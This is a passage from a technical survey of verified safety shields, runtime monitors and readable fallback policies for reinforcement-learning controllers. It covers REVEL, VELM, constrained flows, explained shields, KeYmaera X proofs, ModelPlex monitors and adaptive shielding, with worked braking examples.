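PROPEL produces readable policies but has no safeguard against crashes during training. A fixed shield provides one, but it doesn't become less cautious as training proceeds. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) combines the two approaches in REVEL, which repeatedly projects the learned policy onto a class of simple policies that a computer can prove safe. Each projection gives the robot a new shield and a new monitor.

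### The policy that REVEL runs

REVEL's policy has three parts: a neural network f, a shield g and a set of states φ. The shield is a complete fallback policy with a short formula. The set φ is an *inductive invariant* for the shield, which means that it contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the robot can't leave it while the shield is in control. In state s, the robot follows this rule:

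```
if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies in φ:   run f(s)
else:                                      run g(s)
```

P# is a *worst-case model*. It returns every next state that could follow an action, however unlikely.

An invariant depends on one particular controller, whereas a safe set only requires that some control can keep the robot inside. A shield that brakes weakly therefore has a smaller invariant than one that brakes hard. Suppose the wall robot's actual acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.2 m/s². If the shield always commands −1.2 m/s², the robot decelerates by at least 1 m/s² and stops within v²/2 metres, so φ can contain all states with d ≥ v²/2.

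At d = 2.5 and v = 2, the network proposes +0.5 m/s². In the worst case the real acceleration is 0.7 m/s², which leaves a gap of 2.30 metres and a speed of 2.07 m/s. The shield would then need 2.14 metres to stop, so the monitor accepts the action. If the worst case happens and the network proposes +0.5 again, the gap could fall to 2.09 metres while the stopping distance rises to 2.29, so the monitor rejects the second action and the shield brakes.

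A shield that commanded −2 m/s² would decelerate the robot by at least 1.8 m/s² and stop it from the same speed within 1.27 metres. With that shield, the monitor would have accepted both actions. Improving the shield therefore also allows the network to take more of the actions it proposes.

### Lift, update and project

An engineer supplies the first shield and a proof that it is safe. REVEL then repeats three steps:

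1. **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current shield, for example with DAgger. The network, the shield and its invariant form the combined policy.
2. **Update.** Improve the network by policy gradient, leaving the shield and the invariant unchanged.
3. **Project.** Find the provably safe simple policy that is closest to the combined policy, and compute its invariant. This policy becomes the next shield.

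For example, if the wall robot's network learns to brake late and hard, the next shield can copy this behaviour and have a larger invariant.

None of these steps requires a proof about the network. During the first two, safety depends only on the shield and the invariant, so the robot stays safe whatever action the network proposes. The monitor needs only the network's proposed action in the current state, and the verifier in the third step checks only the new shield. Verifying the network itself would mean covering its behaviour in every state the robot might reach. When Anderson and colleagues tried this with leading tools of the time, the tools failed to verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour.

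### How the projection finds a safe rule

REVEL's shields are piecewise linear, with one linear rule for each region of the state space. The projection starts from the current shield and refines it over several rounds. In each round, REVEL splits one region in two and fits a new linear rule in each part. It keeps the change if the new shield imitates the combined policy better than the best one so far.

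Each rule has to be both provably safe and a good imitation. Before every gradient step, the program sets a lower and an upper limit on each of the rule's parameters, which forms a box around their current values. It searches the box for unsafe rules and trims the box to exclude them, until the verifier can prove that every remaining rule is safe. The program then takes the gradient step and, if the new parameters fall outside the box, moves them to the nearest point inside.

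Suppose the wall robot starts 3 metres from the line at 2 m/s, follows commands exactly, and has the shield a = −k·v with k = 0.9. The network brakes more gently than this shield, so a smaller k would imitate it better. The first box of k values might run from 0.6 to 1. With k = 0.6 the robot would need 3.23 metres to stop, more than the 3 metres available, so the program trims the box to 0.7 to 1.

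The verifier checks all these rules at once by calculating with ranges. The first acceleration lies between −2 and −1.4 m/s², so the speed after one period lies between 1.8 and 1.86 m/s. Continuing the calculation with the upper bound on speed shows that no rule in the box lets the robot travel more than 2.76 metres. If the gradient step gives k = 0.66, the program moves k back to 0.7.

In the next iteration, the program computes a new box around 0.7. This box can extend down to 0.65, where the robot would need 2.98 metres, so k can now reach 0.66. Because the box moves with the rule, REVEL only has to verify a narrow strip of rules instead of finding all the safe ones in advance.

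### What frequent interventions cost

Anderson and colleagues extend PROPEL's regret bound to REVEL. If g* is the best shield in the class and J is the expected cost, then over T rounds

average expected cost of the shields − J(g*) = O(σ·√(1/T + ε) + β + L·ζ)

The first two terms are the same as in PROPEL's bound. In the new term, ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield takes over, and L measures how quickly the gradient of the cost can change between policies.

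The last term appears because the robot's action doesn't depend on the network when the shield is in control. The learner gets no useful gradient from those steps, so the update is biased. More rounds of training remove this bias only if the shield also intervenes less often.

As with PROPEL, the proof assumes a convex cost function. The bound applies to the sequence of shields, but REVEL's final output is the combined policy, in which the network usually chooses the action.

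### The 2020 experiments

The experiments covered ten simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task and five new shields per run. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, which received a reward penalty for violations, and with CPO, a constrained algorithm. They also ran a version of REVEL that kept the first shield throughout. The table shows the average number of violations per training run and the share of REVEL's training time spent computing shields.

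| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time spent on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| Road with speed limit | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| Road, two dimensions | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| Obstacle beside the path | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| Obstacle on the path | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
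| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks. REVEL's proof rules out violations as long as the worst-case model includes everything the simulator can do. The proof covers a fixed number of steps from any state in the invariant, so it would not by itself guarantee safety for a robot that runs indefinitely.

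Updating the shield lowered the cost on four tasks, substantially so on the noisy road and the mountain car. On the other six, REVEL did not outperform the fixed shield. In the cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down earlier, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing. With an obstacle on the path, the fixed shield's intervention visibly bent the robot's route, but REVEL's route was smooth.

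REVEL's cost was competitive with DDPG's, or better, on seven tasks. It beat CPO on four and was slightly worse on two.

The proofs took most of the computing time. Shield synthesis took 87% of training time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control tasks, whose safety rules were simple enough for quick proofs. In the task with an obstacle beside the path, computing the shields took 7.7 hours and training the network took 1.2 hours.

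### The hand-made model and the small state spaces

Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model by hand for each task from the simulation's physics. To keep verification feasible, they replaced curves such as sines with straight lines above and below them. For a real robot, someone would also have to bound effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. If the bounds are too narrow, the proof doesn't apply to the robot, and if they are too wide, the monitor rejects many harmless actions. REVEL also keeps the same model throughout training, so it can't use what the robot learns about its own motion.

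Three of REVEL's four creators addressed this in a later method, SPICE, which learns the model from the robot's own data (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*). At each step, SPICE approximates the learned model by a linear one with an error range. It then works backwards from the safety rule to find which sequences of actions are safe for the next few steps, and takes the first action of the safe sequence that starts closest to the network's proposal. Because SPICE projects individual actions, it has no readable fallback policy.

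One of their examples is a car with a speed limit of 1. At a speed of 0.9, each time step adds 0.1 times the acceleration and an error of up to 0.01. To stay within the speed limit after one step, the car can accelerate by at most 0.9. If it cannot brake on the second step, the maximum acceleration drops to 0.8, because the errors from both steps could add up.

SPICE no longer needs the hand-made model, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee. Under its theorem, the robot is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i, where δ is the chance that the model's error exceeds its bound. For δ = 0.1% and 100 steps, this minimum is about 90%. The robot has no protection in the first round of training, when a random policy collects the data for the first model.

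On REVEL's ten tasks, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average, but it still had 286 in cruise control and 1,211 on the pendulum. The linear approximation is accurate only near the current state, which also limits how far ahead SPICE can check.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, by Wang and Zhu, returns to a structure more like REVEL's. Its method, VELM, learns equations of motion in ordinary mathematical notation by searching through combinations of sums, products, sines and cosines. For a cart balancing a pole, one learned equation gives the next position as the current position plus 0.02 times the speed. VELM adds an error range wide enough to cover every transition in the data.

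VELM then distils the network into a linear controller with a separate formula for each time step, and adjusts this controller until a verifier can prove it safe in the learned model for the whole task. The proof yields a set of states that the controller can reach. The monitor accepts the network's action if every predicted next state is in the part of this set reachable by that time step. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over.

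In tests on ten tasks, six of them from the earlier work, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE. Its shield also intervened less on nine of the ten. On the cart and pole, it took over in 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE. Wang and Zhu attribute much of the difference to errors in SPICE's linear approximation. But VELM's guarantee is also probabilistic and does not cover the first policy. An error larger than any in the data could still take the robot outside the verified set.

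VELM also loses some readability. With four state variables and one action, a linear controller has five numbers per time step, or 500 for a task of 100 steps. The learned equations would be easier to read than this controller.

These methods have made only modest progress on larger state spaces. Wang and Zhu describe a seven-variable model of a molecular network as challenging, and the shield had to take over in 49% of its steps. By comparison, a six-joint robot arm has twelve state variables.

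*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) relies on people to write a symbolic controller that permits several actions and to prove it safe in an interactive theorem prover, which checks the proof as they build it. Automatic methods often limit the proof to a fixed number of steps or divide the state space into cells. A hand-guided proof can avoid both restrictions, but it requires an expert.

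Verifying networks during training has also become more practical since 2020. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) gradually increase the number of steps for which they can prove a network safe, and reuse results from earlier checks. On five control problems, they proved safety for up to about ten times as many steps as earlier methods. This weakens one of the original reasons for REVEL's simple shields, although the method does not produce anything that a person can read.

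### Building the constraints into the policy

Another way to combine safety with readability is to give the policy a final stage that can output only permitted actions. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) builds this stage from a sequence of simple functions, one for each constraint. The sequence is a *normalizing flow*, which means that its functions are invertible and together turn a simple probability distribution into a more complicated one. The functions in a flow are usually learned from data, but here people write them.

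The network first draws an action from a bell curve that covers all numbers. Each function then squeezes the result into the range that its constraint allows. Take the wall robot at d = 1.295 and v = 2.1, where the safe accelerations for the next period run from −2 to −0.16 m/s². A suitable function for a network output x is

a = −2 + 1.84 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function maps network outputs of 0.5 and 1 to accelerations of −0.85 and −0.65. Action projection would have sent −0.16 for both, so the learner could not have distinguished them, which is the aliasing problem. The function avoids this because it is invertible, so different outputs always lead to different actions. It changes every output, including those that were already safe, so the network has to train with it from the start.

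Rietz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point that moves around a rectangular obstacle and has to keep its battery above 20%. One function squeezes the action into a rectangle that excludes collisions. The other squeezes it into a circle that shrinks and moves towards the nearest charging station as the battery runs down. Plotting the actions before and after each function shows which constraint changed them, and can also reveal mistakes, such as a rectangle that extends into an obstacle.

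The functions run from least to most important. If two constraints conflict, the last one applied takes precedence, so here the point avoids the obstacle even if its battery then falls below the limit. Rietz and colleagues write that the final actions satisfy all constraints when these are compatible, but this depends on the functions.

Suppose a lower-priority rule allows velocities from −2 to −0.5 m/s, and a higher-priority rule allows −1 to 3 m/s. Both permit −0.7 m/s. But if the last function is 1 + 2·tanh(x), it turns an action of −0.5 into +0.08, which violates the lower-priority rule. In general, only the last constraint is certain to hold.

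In three training runs, the policy learned as quickly as one without constraints and had almost no violations throughout. A policy penalized 100 points per violation became overcautious and performed poorly. A constrained algorithm that adjusted its penalty automatically came close to the best return only at the end of training, after many early violations.

The task was easy in that each action moved the point directly, without momentum. For a robot that needs time to brake, finding the allowed actions requires first computing a safe set. The method also assumes that the allowed actions for each constraint form a convex set. The network that produces the first distribution remains unreadable.

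### Explaining the shield

People who work with a robot may care more about why it refused a command than about its fallback formula. They can't learn the reason from an ordinary shield, because it is a table of allowed actions that may have thousands of entries. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain such a shield with three levels of trees.

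In this method, the risk of an action is the probability of a violation within a chosen number of steps if the robot takes that action and then the safest available action at every later step. The user sets a limit on this risk. A state is "safe" if every action is within the limit, "critical" if only some are, "dangerous" if none are but no violation has occurred, and "unsafe" once one has. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the action with the lowest risk.

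In the braking example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an object is at position 7, so they are 4 metres apart. An operator asks why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its speed.

| Level | What the tree explains | Explanation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risk of the current state | The distance is between 3 and 10 metres, so the state is critical |
| 2 | Allowed actions | The distance is under 5 metres, so the vehicle may only brake |
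| 3 | Consequences of a forbidden action | Keeping speed leads to position 5, and even if the vehicle then brakes, the distance reaches zero within two steps |

The program learns the first tree in advance, since it covers all states, and computes the other two on request. The second tree stays small because it covers only the states in one leaf of the first. When outcomes are random, the third tree collects the most likely ways to fail until their total probability exceeds the limit. In a grid world with slippery ice, for example, the tree showed that one move had at least an 8% chance of ending in a hole, above the limit of 7.5%.

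Rieder and colleagues compared the size of the shield's table with the sizes of a single tree for the whole shield and of their first two levels. Tree sizes are node counts, and the last column gives averages.

| Task | Table entries | Single tree | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Highway, 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
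| Highway, 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing aircraft, slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

All the trees are far smaller than the tables, but splitting the explanation into levels helps much more on some tasks than on others. With variable speed and three lanes, a person typically reads at most about 100 nodes instead of 555. With fixed speed or slippery ground, the two levels together are about as large as the single tree or slightly larger. The averages can also hide large trees, such as a second-level tree with 81 nodes in the two-lane task with variable speed. For the largest task, the paper's appendix gives somewhat different sizes, with just under 70 nodes for the first level and an average of 36 for the second.

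Keeping the trees small depends on people choosing good quantities for them to test, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle or the distance left after braking. In the largest task, one extra quantity for a few special cases would have made the first tree much smaller, but finding it takes knowledge of the task. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by tree size and have not yet run a user study.

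The trees classify states exactly as the shield's model does, so they repeat its mistakes. In the highway task with three lanes and variable speed, a few crashes occurred during training despite the shield because the model did not match the simulator exactly. A tree could have given a clear but wrong explanation of why those actions were safe. The trees also explain only the shield, so an operator can use them to see why keeping speed is forbidden but not why the network favored that action.

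### Rules mined from demonstrations

An early variant builds a readable monitor from recorded behaviour, without a model. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022) fit a decision tree to an expert's states and actions and turn its branches into rules such as "if the gap is small and the speed is high, brake". They keep a rule only if it applies often enough and the expert usually followed it, which in their experiments meant covering at least 0.5% of the recorded states and matching the expert's action in at least 95% of those. If the learner's action contradicts a rule, the monitor substitutes the rule's action.

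The experts were trained neural policies, and the learner was an untrained policy that acted randomly. On the cart and pole, the learner alone scored between 8 and 95 points. With the unfiltered rules, it sometimes matched the expert, but its score dropped to 167 in some episodes. These rules specify an action for every state, so they replace the learner entirely. The result shows how well a tree can imitate the expert but provides little evidence about monitoring. The filtered rules, which leave some choices to the learner, gave similar results on this task.

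The rules also reproduced the expert's bad habits. In a simulated moon landing, the expert tried to reach the landing pad even from far away. The rules forced the untrained policy into the same risky manoeuvres, and it crashed when a simple landing elsewhere would have been safer. The rules brought no improvement on a two-legged walking robot, whose expert had not mastered the task.

Müller and colleagues say that their method can guarantee avoiding wrong decisions only if the demonstrations include every critical state. Even then, the guarantee would fail if the expert acted unsafely in one of those states or if the frequency filter removed a rule that rarely applies, as it is likely to do with rules for rare emergencies.

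### Which parts become readable and what each method guarantees

| Method | What people can read | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL | The shield's linear rules | No violation for a fixed number of steps, if the worst-case model is correct |
| VELM | The learned equations and, with effort, the shield | Safe with high probability after the first round, if the learned model is accurate |
| Constrained flows | How each constraint changes an action | The highest-priority constraint holds, if its function is correct |
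| Explained shields | Why the shield allows or forbids an action | Same as the underlying shield |
| Mined rules | The rules that override the learner | None in practice |

REVEL gives the strongest guarantee for continuous actions, but its readability is easy to overstate. The shield imitates the combined policy, so its rules roughly describe what the network has learned. The network still chooses most actions, and the shield's rules may not capture how it does so. Anderson and colleagues chose linear rules because such rules are easy to verify, and did not test whether people understand the resulting shields.

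If people need to read the policy that drives the robot, it is better to verify a small tree directly, as VESPA does. König and colleagues point out that such a policy does not need a shield at deployment. REVEL suits tasks for which no small tree performs well enough and engineers can write a reliable worst-case model. Explained shields are more useful for operators dealing with unexpected stops, who can use them to get answers about a particular intervention.

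All of these methods also rely on correct measurements. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception as well as the environment. If a sensor reports 6 metres when the object is 4 metres away, the explanation taken from the second-level tree in the braking example will be that the vehicle may keep its speed.

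## Proving the monitor correct

If a monitor is supposed to make an untrusted network safe, people need good reasons to trust the monitor. "The monitor is correct" combines four claims, and each needs its own proof:

1. In the model, a robot whose actions all satisfy a certain condition never leaves the safe set.
2. Every action that passes the runtime check satisfies this condition.
3. The code on the robot's processor computes the check correctly, despite rounding.
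4. The code finishes before the action is due.

For the wall robot, a few lines of algebra prove the first claim. Full braking keeps h = d − v²/4 constant, and the claim follows by induction. The robot could still hit the wall if someone typed v²/8 instead of v²/4, or if the check sometimes took half a second. For more complicated robots, the algebra is long enough that people make mistakes in it, so researchers have a computer check the proof.

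### Differential dynamic logic

A robot's computer makes decisions at separate moments, but the robot moves continuously in between. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) describes both in a *hybrid program*, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) explains the logic and the tools built on it.

The hybrid program below is for the wall robot. It adapts the opening example of *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, in which a train must stop before the end of its assigned track.

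```
repeat any number of times:
    choose one:
        a := −B
        a := A, allowed only if
             d − v·T − A·T²/2 − (v + A·T)²/(2B) ≥ 0
    t := 0
    follow d' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1
        for any length of time, while t ≤ T and v ≥ 0
```

A is full acceleration, B is full braking, and T is the longest time between two decisions. The prime marks a rate of change, so d' = −v means the gap shrinks at the robot's speed.

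The program doesn't specify which of the two options the controller chooses, so a safety proof has to cover both. The same proof then holds for every controller that makes only permitted choices, including networks that haven't been trained yet. The program also doesn't specify how long the motion lasts, so the controller doesn't have to make decisions at regular intervals.

In dL, [program] P means that P is true after every possible run of the program. The safety claim for the wall robot is

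if A, B and T are positive, v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B), then [program] d ≥ 0

Because a run can end at any moment of the motion, this covers the time between decisions too.

The rules of the logic break a program into smaller pieces. A choice is safe exactly when both options are safe, for example. For the loop, someone has to find an invariant that is true at the start, implies d ≥ 0, and remains true after each pass. Here v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B) will do, and only the last requirement takes any work:

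- If the robot brakes, d and the braking distance v²/(2B) both fall at the rate v, so the difference between them stays the same.
- If the robot accelerates, the difference shrinks throughout the period and is smallest at the end. After T seconds it equals the expression in the program's test, which is not negative.

The argument for braking uses only the rates of change, so it doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Platzer calls this technique a *differential invariant*. It is useful because the equations for many robots have no simple solution.

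The proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T, so a team can fit different brakes without redoing it. It also covers runs of any length, whereas the proofs for REVEL's shields and VESPA's trees cover a fixed number of steps.

*KeYmaera X* is a theorem prover for dL. Only its core, which has fewer than 2,000 lines of code, can mark a statement as proved, so a bug in the proof search or the user interface cannot produce a false theorem. The rules have also been proved sound in two other theorem provers. The weak point is the arithmetic left over at the end of a proof, which KeYmaera X sends to Mathematica or the solver Z3. Users normally trust the answer. KeYmaera X can instead check certificates for the arithmetic, but Platzer writes that these work in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

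### Turning the proof into a runtime test

The theorem is about a program that chooses between two accelerations, but a network chooses the acceleration on the robot. *ModelPlex*, a tool in KeYmaera X, links the theorem to the robot by turning the verified program into a formula about measured values. It also proves that the program could have chosen any action that satisfies the formula, which establishes the second claim.

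With A = 1, B = 2 and T = 0.1, and with a⁺ for the acceleration the network proposes, the main part of the formula is

a⁺ = −2, or a⁺ = 1 and d − 0.1·v − 0.005 − (v + 0.1)²/4 ≥ 0

The monitor no longer contains the loop or the differential equations, so it only has to do arithmetic. Like the switching filter, it accepts full acceleration at d = 1.5 and v = 2 but rejects it at d = 1.295 and v = 2.1. It would always reject a proposal of +0.5, because the verified program never permits that value. Engineers therefore try to write a program that permits as many actions as they can prove safe.

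This formula is a *controller monitor*, which checks the command. A *model monitor* checks whether the robot then moves as the equations predict. For full braking, eliminating time from the equations gives

v² − (v⁺)² = 4·(d − d⁺)

where d⁺ and v⁺ are the next measurements. Suppose the robot brakes at d = 1.5 and v = 2. After 0.1 seconds it should be at d = 1.31 with v = 1.8, and both sides of the equation are then 0.76. If a wet floor halves the braking, the sensors instead report 1.305 and 1.9. The left side is then 0.39 and the right side 0.78, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The controller monitor accepts the command in both cases, because braking is always allowed.

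The monitor raises the alarm after the robot has departed from the model. The usual response is to switch to the fallback, but the proof that the fallback works assumes the same model.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is safe. In one of Platzer's examples, a bouncing ball provably never rises above the height from which it fell. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so it violates both monitors, even though the loss only keeps it lower.

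An exact equation would also fail on any robot with noisy sensors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure their whole state exactly.

### A neural network driving on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies these tools to a simulated car that a neural network drives along a single lane. In the model, the car in front can change its acceleration at any time. The network's car makes a decision at least every T seconds and is guaranteed only a minimum level of braking.

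The safety condition compares where the two cars would stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the rear car's guaranteed braking is only 5 m/s². They need 25 and 40 metres to stop, so the rear car must leave at least 15 metres plus a car's length. If it holds its speed for half a second before its next decision, it needs another 10 metres. The fallback is to brake when the other car is ahead and to accelerate when it is behind.

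The main proof for each of these two situations has more than 20,000 elementary steps, and KeYmaera X checked it in under 20 seconds. The proofs rule out a collision in the model however long the trip lasts.

Prebet and colleagues then used the ModelPlex formula in three ways. A monitor replaces a forbidden action with the fallback. A shield instead picks the allowed action the network rates highest. The third use is offline and needs no monitor on the car. A verifier searches the whole safe set for states in which the network would choose a forbidden action.

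Prebet and colleagues first had to resolve a mismatch between the written specification and the simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the networks supplied with the task, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car was moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" set the target to 15 m/s, so the car sped up. They trained a new network with direct commands to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

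The new network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its guaranteed braking. With either the monitor or the shield, it had no crashes in 1,000 runs, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The shield kept more of the network's behaviour, as the shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of steps, while the monitored car never did.

The network could learn little about emergency stops because the cars in the training simulator rarely make them. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network on frequent emergency stops, and started 80% of the training runs in states from which the car could still avoid a crash. The smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the offline verifier still found thousands of regions where the network chose forbidden actions.

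| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes reproduced, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced, front car braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crashes come from simulations started in the unsafe regions, so they do not measure how often the cars would crash in ordinary driving. The two columns are also not directly comparable, because the second check covered up to five cars and the first only two. The second column still shows how much 1,000 successful tests can miss.

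In 221 of the second network's crashes, the car would have crashed even with full braking from the start, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator computes motion in small steps, and the errors add up. For example, the wall robot needs exactly 1 metre to stop from 2 m/s, but a simulator that moves it through each 0.1-second step at the speed it had when the step began gives 1.1 metres. Steps of 0.01 seconds give 1.01 metres. Simulating the car with finer steps eliminated the crashes under full braking, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

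Prebet and colleagues also changed the shield to suit the simulator. The original design applies the safety check only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, which would have switched the check off in most states, so they relaxed this requirement. They also adjusted the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the crash-free simulations. Considered only as test results, 1,000 runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.3%.

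### A shield that becomes less cautious

If the proof and the monitor's formula keep the braking rate as a symbol B instead of a fixed number, the robot can also start with a pessimistic value for B and improve it while driving, and the proof still applies. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, develops this idea into a language for writing shields.

Suppose the maker of the wall robot guarantees only 1 m/s² of braking. The monitor must then allow 2 metres for stopping from 2 m/s. The robot measures its actual braking as it drives, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To keep the probability of overestimating the braking to at most one in ten million, the monitor must subtract 5.2 standard deviations from a single measurement. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces the random error by a factor of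 five.

| What the monitor knows | Braking it can rely on (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 2 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's guarantee | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| One measurement of 1.9 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| 25 measurements with an average of 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.11 |

The designer has to prove that new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. This is clear for the wall robot, because stronger guaranteed braking only adds states to the safe set.

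Each update uses up part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the user accepts for a run. The theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the budget. Once the budget is used up, the robot's level of caution stays fixed and the guarantee still holds. With a budget of one in ten million per run, the probability of any failure in 10,000 runs is at most 0.1%.

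These probabilities would be wrong if the robot could take 25 measurements and keep only the most favourable one. The software must therefore choose which measurements to combine without using their values, and it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

The unknown can also vary from place to place. One of the simulated trains runs on track of unknown slope, where the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre. A measurement from 10 metres back is still useful, but the shield has to add a margin of 10·k. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but includes some from farther back, which need larger margins. Feng and colleagues let the learner find the balance, and the learned balance did about as well as the best fixed rule on both kinds of track they tried.

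They tested the shields on four simulated tasks, one with two settings. The table gives average returns after training and, for the agent without a shield, the average number of crashes during training. Neither kind of shield allowed a crash in any run.

| Task | No shield | Crashes in training | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train, irregular track | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
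| Train, smoother track | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

On every task, learning recovered more than half of the return lost with the fixed shield. The bridge task was impossible with the fixed shield, because the robot didn't know where along the river it could cross safely. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge. All results are averages over only three training runs.

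The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X could prove 27 automatically or with a trivial hint, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the others in under an hour. Writing the shield also takes expertise, because the designer has to state the noise distribution and limits such as k correctly. A sensor with a constant bias, for example, would invalidate the probabilities.

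### From the formula to running code

ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, but processors round their results. If the exact value of the wall robot's test is slightly negative, the computed value may be zero, and the monitor accepts an action that it should refuse. The robot would overrun the line by far less than the width of an atom, but the induction fails because the robot is no longer in the safe set at the next step. An implementation can round every operation in the direction that favours refusal, so that it accepts an action only if the exact test would also pass.

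*VeriPhy* addresses the third claim, that the code computes the check correctly. Platzer describes it as software that turns a model verified in KeYmaera X into machine code for the monitor and the fallback, with a chain of proofs linking the model to the code. The last step uses a compiler for the programming language CakeML that has itself been proved correct. A bug in an ordinary compiler could produce machine code that violates what the earlier proofs established. The resulting program checks and corrects the commands of a separate, unverified controller, and reports when the robot's motion departs from the model.

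Researchers do not always use this tool in their experiments. Prebet and colleagues wrote their monitor in Python, without VeriPhy's guarantees about the code.

The fourth claim concerns time. The wall robot's hybrid program assumes that each decision is instantaneous and that the next one comes within T seconds. If the computer can guarantee only a longer T, the formula remains valid but the monitor becomes more cautious. At 2 m/s, it permits full acceleration when the gap is at least 1.31 metres with T = 0.1, but requires at least 1.63 metres with T = 0.2. If the computer misses the assumed deadline, the proof no longer applies.

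Feng and colleagues argue that their shields have a small and predictable running time because the check is a formula of fixed size. They measured an average of 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step in unoptimised Python, most of it spent processing measurements. Proving that the monitor always meets its deadline requires an analysis of the slowest possible execution, not the average, on the robot's own processor, including delays from other programs that share it. Neither the neural car nor the adaptive shields come with such an analysis.

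### Verifying a barrier function that is a neural network

If nobody can write a control barrier function h by hand, a neural network can learn one. A verifier then has to prove that h is negative in every unsafe state and that, wherever h is not negative, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition. This proof is done once, before the robot runs, and covers only the monitor's network, so the policy can be any network.

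The exact approach works for networks built from *ReLU* units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides and computes a linear formula in each. A verifier can check the regions one at a time, with extra checks at their borders, where the slope of h jumps. Hongchao Zhang and others published a method of this kind for barrier functions in 2023.

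The number of regions limits this approach. A single layer of 64 ReLU units can create up to 2,081 regions with two state variables, about 680,000 with four, and about 4 trillion with the twelve variables of a six-joint arm. *Hyperlyve* (2026) notes that even counting the regions of a one-layer network is NP-hard. It nevertheless finds exact enumeration practical for a related task, proving that a system settles at its target, because a computer can check many regions in parallel.

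A second approach uses bounds instead of exact formulas. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely applicable version. The verifier calculates a lower bound for the condition over a box of states. If the bound is positive, the condition holds everywhere in the box; otherwise, the verifier splits the box and tries again.

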